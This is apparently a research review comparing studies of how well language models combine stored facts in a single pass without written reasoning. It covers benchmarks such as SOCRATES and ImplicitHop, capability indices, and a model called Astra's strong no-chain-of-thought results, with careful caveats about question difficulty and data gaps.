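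Astra's lead on fact chains in the 19-task test is fairly modest, at 3.6 facts to Gemini 3.8 Flash's 2.8, or about 30%. On arithmetic, where the same author counted how many dependent steps a model could do in one pass, Astra did 7.2 and the next best models 4.1, a lead of about 75%. The author suggests that Astra may have an unusual edge on artificial tasks, or that the smaller lead on facts may be noise.

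### Gains that appear only between studies

The best models of 2024 combined about 8% of the pairs of facts they knew in SOCRATES, and the three open models of 2026 combined 37% to 64% in ImplicitHop. This looks like a roughly four- to eightfold increase in two years.

The rise disappears if the comparison starts from a different result. GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion weights, combined 44% of the pairs of facts it knew on MQuAKE, more than the weakest 2026 model did on ImplicitHop. This doesn't mean GPT-J was better at combining facts, because MQuAKE's questions are easier than ImplicitHop's. ImplicitHop's questions are probably easier than those of SOCRATES.

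GPT-4o would have scored 37% to 64%, by the formula above, on a test where 40% to 74% of the bridges were countries. Looser screening would raise its score further. Scores in the SOCRATES study were about three times as high on a similar set of questions that had not been screened for shortcuts, and ImplicitHop's screening is less strict than that of SOCRATES. The apparent rise could therefore come entirely from differences in the questions, or it could be mostly a real improvement.

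The DeepSeek results don't settle the matter either. DeepSeek-V3 combined 59% of the pairs it knew in Khandelwal and Pavlick's mixture of tasks, and the DeepSeek model in ImplicitHop scored somewhere between 37% and 64%. The ImplicitHop model may be a newer version, and half of the tasks in Khandelwal and Pavlick's mixture had nothing to do with stored facts.

Anyone able to run the three open models could test them on SOCRATES with reasoning switched off to check directly whether they still combine only about 6% of the pairs linked by a year. SOCRATES is free to download, and its facts don't change with time.

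### Results that stayed flat

The most convincing flat result comes from the nearly 7,000 SOCRATES questions involving years. On these questions, models that knew more of the single facts combined barely a larger share of the fact pairs without written steps.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* supports this reading with a controlled experiment. Its models failed to combine facts even when they answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly. After the researchers added combined facts to the training text in nine formats, the models learned to answer new two-hop questions about people who appeared in those combined facts, but never about other people.

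That experiment also suggests a possible cause of gains between model generations. Adding more chained facts to the training text could raise scores for the people and places it mentions without making the model better at chaining in general. On a test full of famous entities, this would look like progress in combining facts. Researchers could detect it by comparing entities that often appear in the middle of a chain with equally well-known ones that rarely do.

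The other flat results are weaker evidence. The flat second-hop measure in the TwoHopFact study didn't score answers, and Khandelwal and Pavlick's plateau comes from comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned one. The test with two invented facts was too hard to distinguish the four models evaluated.

### General capability and knowledge

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each benchmark a difficulty $d$ and each model a capability $c$, and chooses the values that best fit the observed scores:

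$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c - d)}}$$

This can rank models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models link the tests. The two-hop studies have too few such links. GPT-4o connects several studies from 2024 and 2025, and Llama 3 8B connects some of them to Liu and colleagues' 2026 counts. But no named model, except possibly DeepSeek, connects any of these studies to the tests of Astra or of the large open models of 2026.

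Epoch AI's index was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. Astra's gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in 13 months is close to the trend of about 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the leading models since September 2024.

Astra did unusually well on tasks without written reasoning. *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* uses the same fitting method to combine the 19 tasks into an index, scaled so that 10 points double a model's odds of solving a problem. Astra scored 31 points above the next model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which multiplies the odds by 8.6. On a problem that Fable 5.1 solves half the time, Astra would succeed about 90% of the time. The paper also plots this index against Epoch AI's. Astra is well above the level that its general capability predicts, although other recent models were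 already moving in that direction.

Knowledge doesn't explain the jump. In the same author's test of obscure facts, Astra was close to the best models but did not come first. The author finds that such knowledge usually increases with a model's total number of weights. Astra therefore seems to do much more without written reasoning than models with similar knowledge normally do.

This fits the hypothesis that Astra is a looped transformer. As a rough approximation, the author assumes that running the same weights twice leaves a model's knowledge unchanged but lets it reason silently like a model twice its size. In the author's tests, two small open looped models, Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B, scored above the trend for ordinary models on the no-reasoning index but not on obscure facts. The author considers these results too noisy to support much, and the unlooped Nanbeige model used for comparison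 came from a different training run.

Astra's lead is also uneven. The author split the 19 tasks into artificial ones and the rest, which include contest mathematics, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA, and the fact chains. Astra scored about 25 points higher on the artificial tasks than its score on the rest would predict. Its large gain is therefore mostly in computation without written reasoning, and its gain in combining remembered facts is smaller. The author warns that the research relied heavily on language models and that exact values depend on choices made during the work.

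Between GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, models' knowledge of facts grew faster than their ability to combine them, and in SOCRATES, knowing more facts barely helped on questions involving years. With Astra, by contrast, reasoning without written steps improved more than either knowledge or general capability.

General benchmarks offer only a rough comparison with these results, because most of them let a model reason at length. Their scores also depend on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the system also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. A two-hop test of a single pass allows neither notes nor hidden reasoning.

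### Years without a fixed question set

For 2020 to 2023, no experiment in the table tests the leading commercial models on the same two-hop questions. The studies from 2024 and 2025 did not test the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. GPT-J and Llama 3 8B were tested on questions from the same source, but they are small models released three years apart, with no comparable results for models in between.

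Coverage is best from January 2024 to April 2025, the dates of the earliest and latest model versions that Balesni and colleagues tested on real facts. The questions for all 18 models came from one pool, but each model's score covers only facts it could recall.

The table has another gap from May 2025 to the summer of 2026, with no stated scores for successive model generations on the same set of two-hop questions. The 19-task index ranks at least 36 models and may cover part of this period, but its author states fact-chain lengths only for Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash and shows the others in a chart. Press and colleagues' 2022 paper on the GPT-3 family and a Redwood Research post on two-hop and three-hop latent reasoning may fill some of the missing years, but none of the figures here come from either.

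Researchers could produce many of the missing results for open models, since GPT-J, LLaMA-2 and Llama 3 can still be downloaded. A newer model should get most of the single facts in the older question sets right, because Zhong and colleagues kept facts that GPT-J answered correctly, and Yang and colleagues dropped any that every open model they tested got wrong. The one-hop filter would therefore remove few questions. However, both sets have been public for years, so a newer model may have been trained on the answers.
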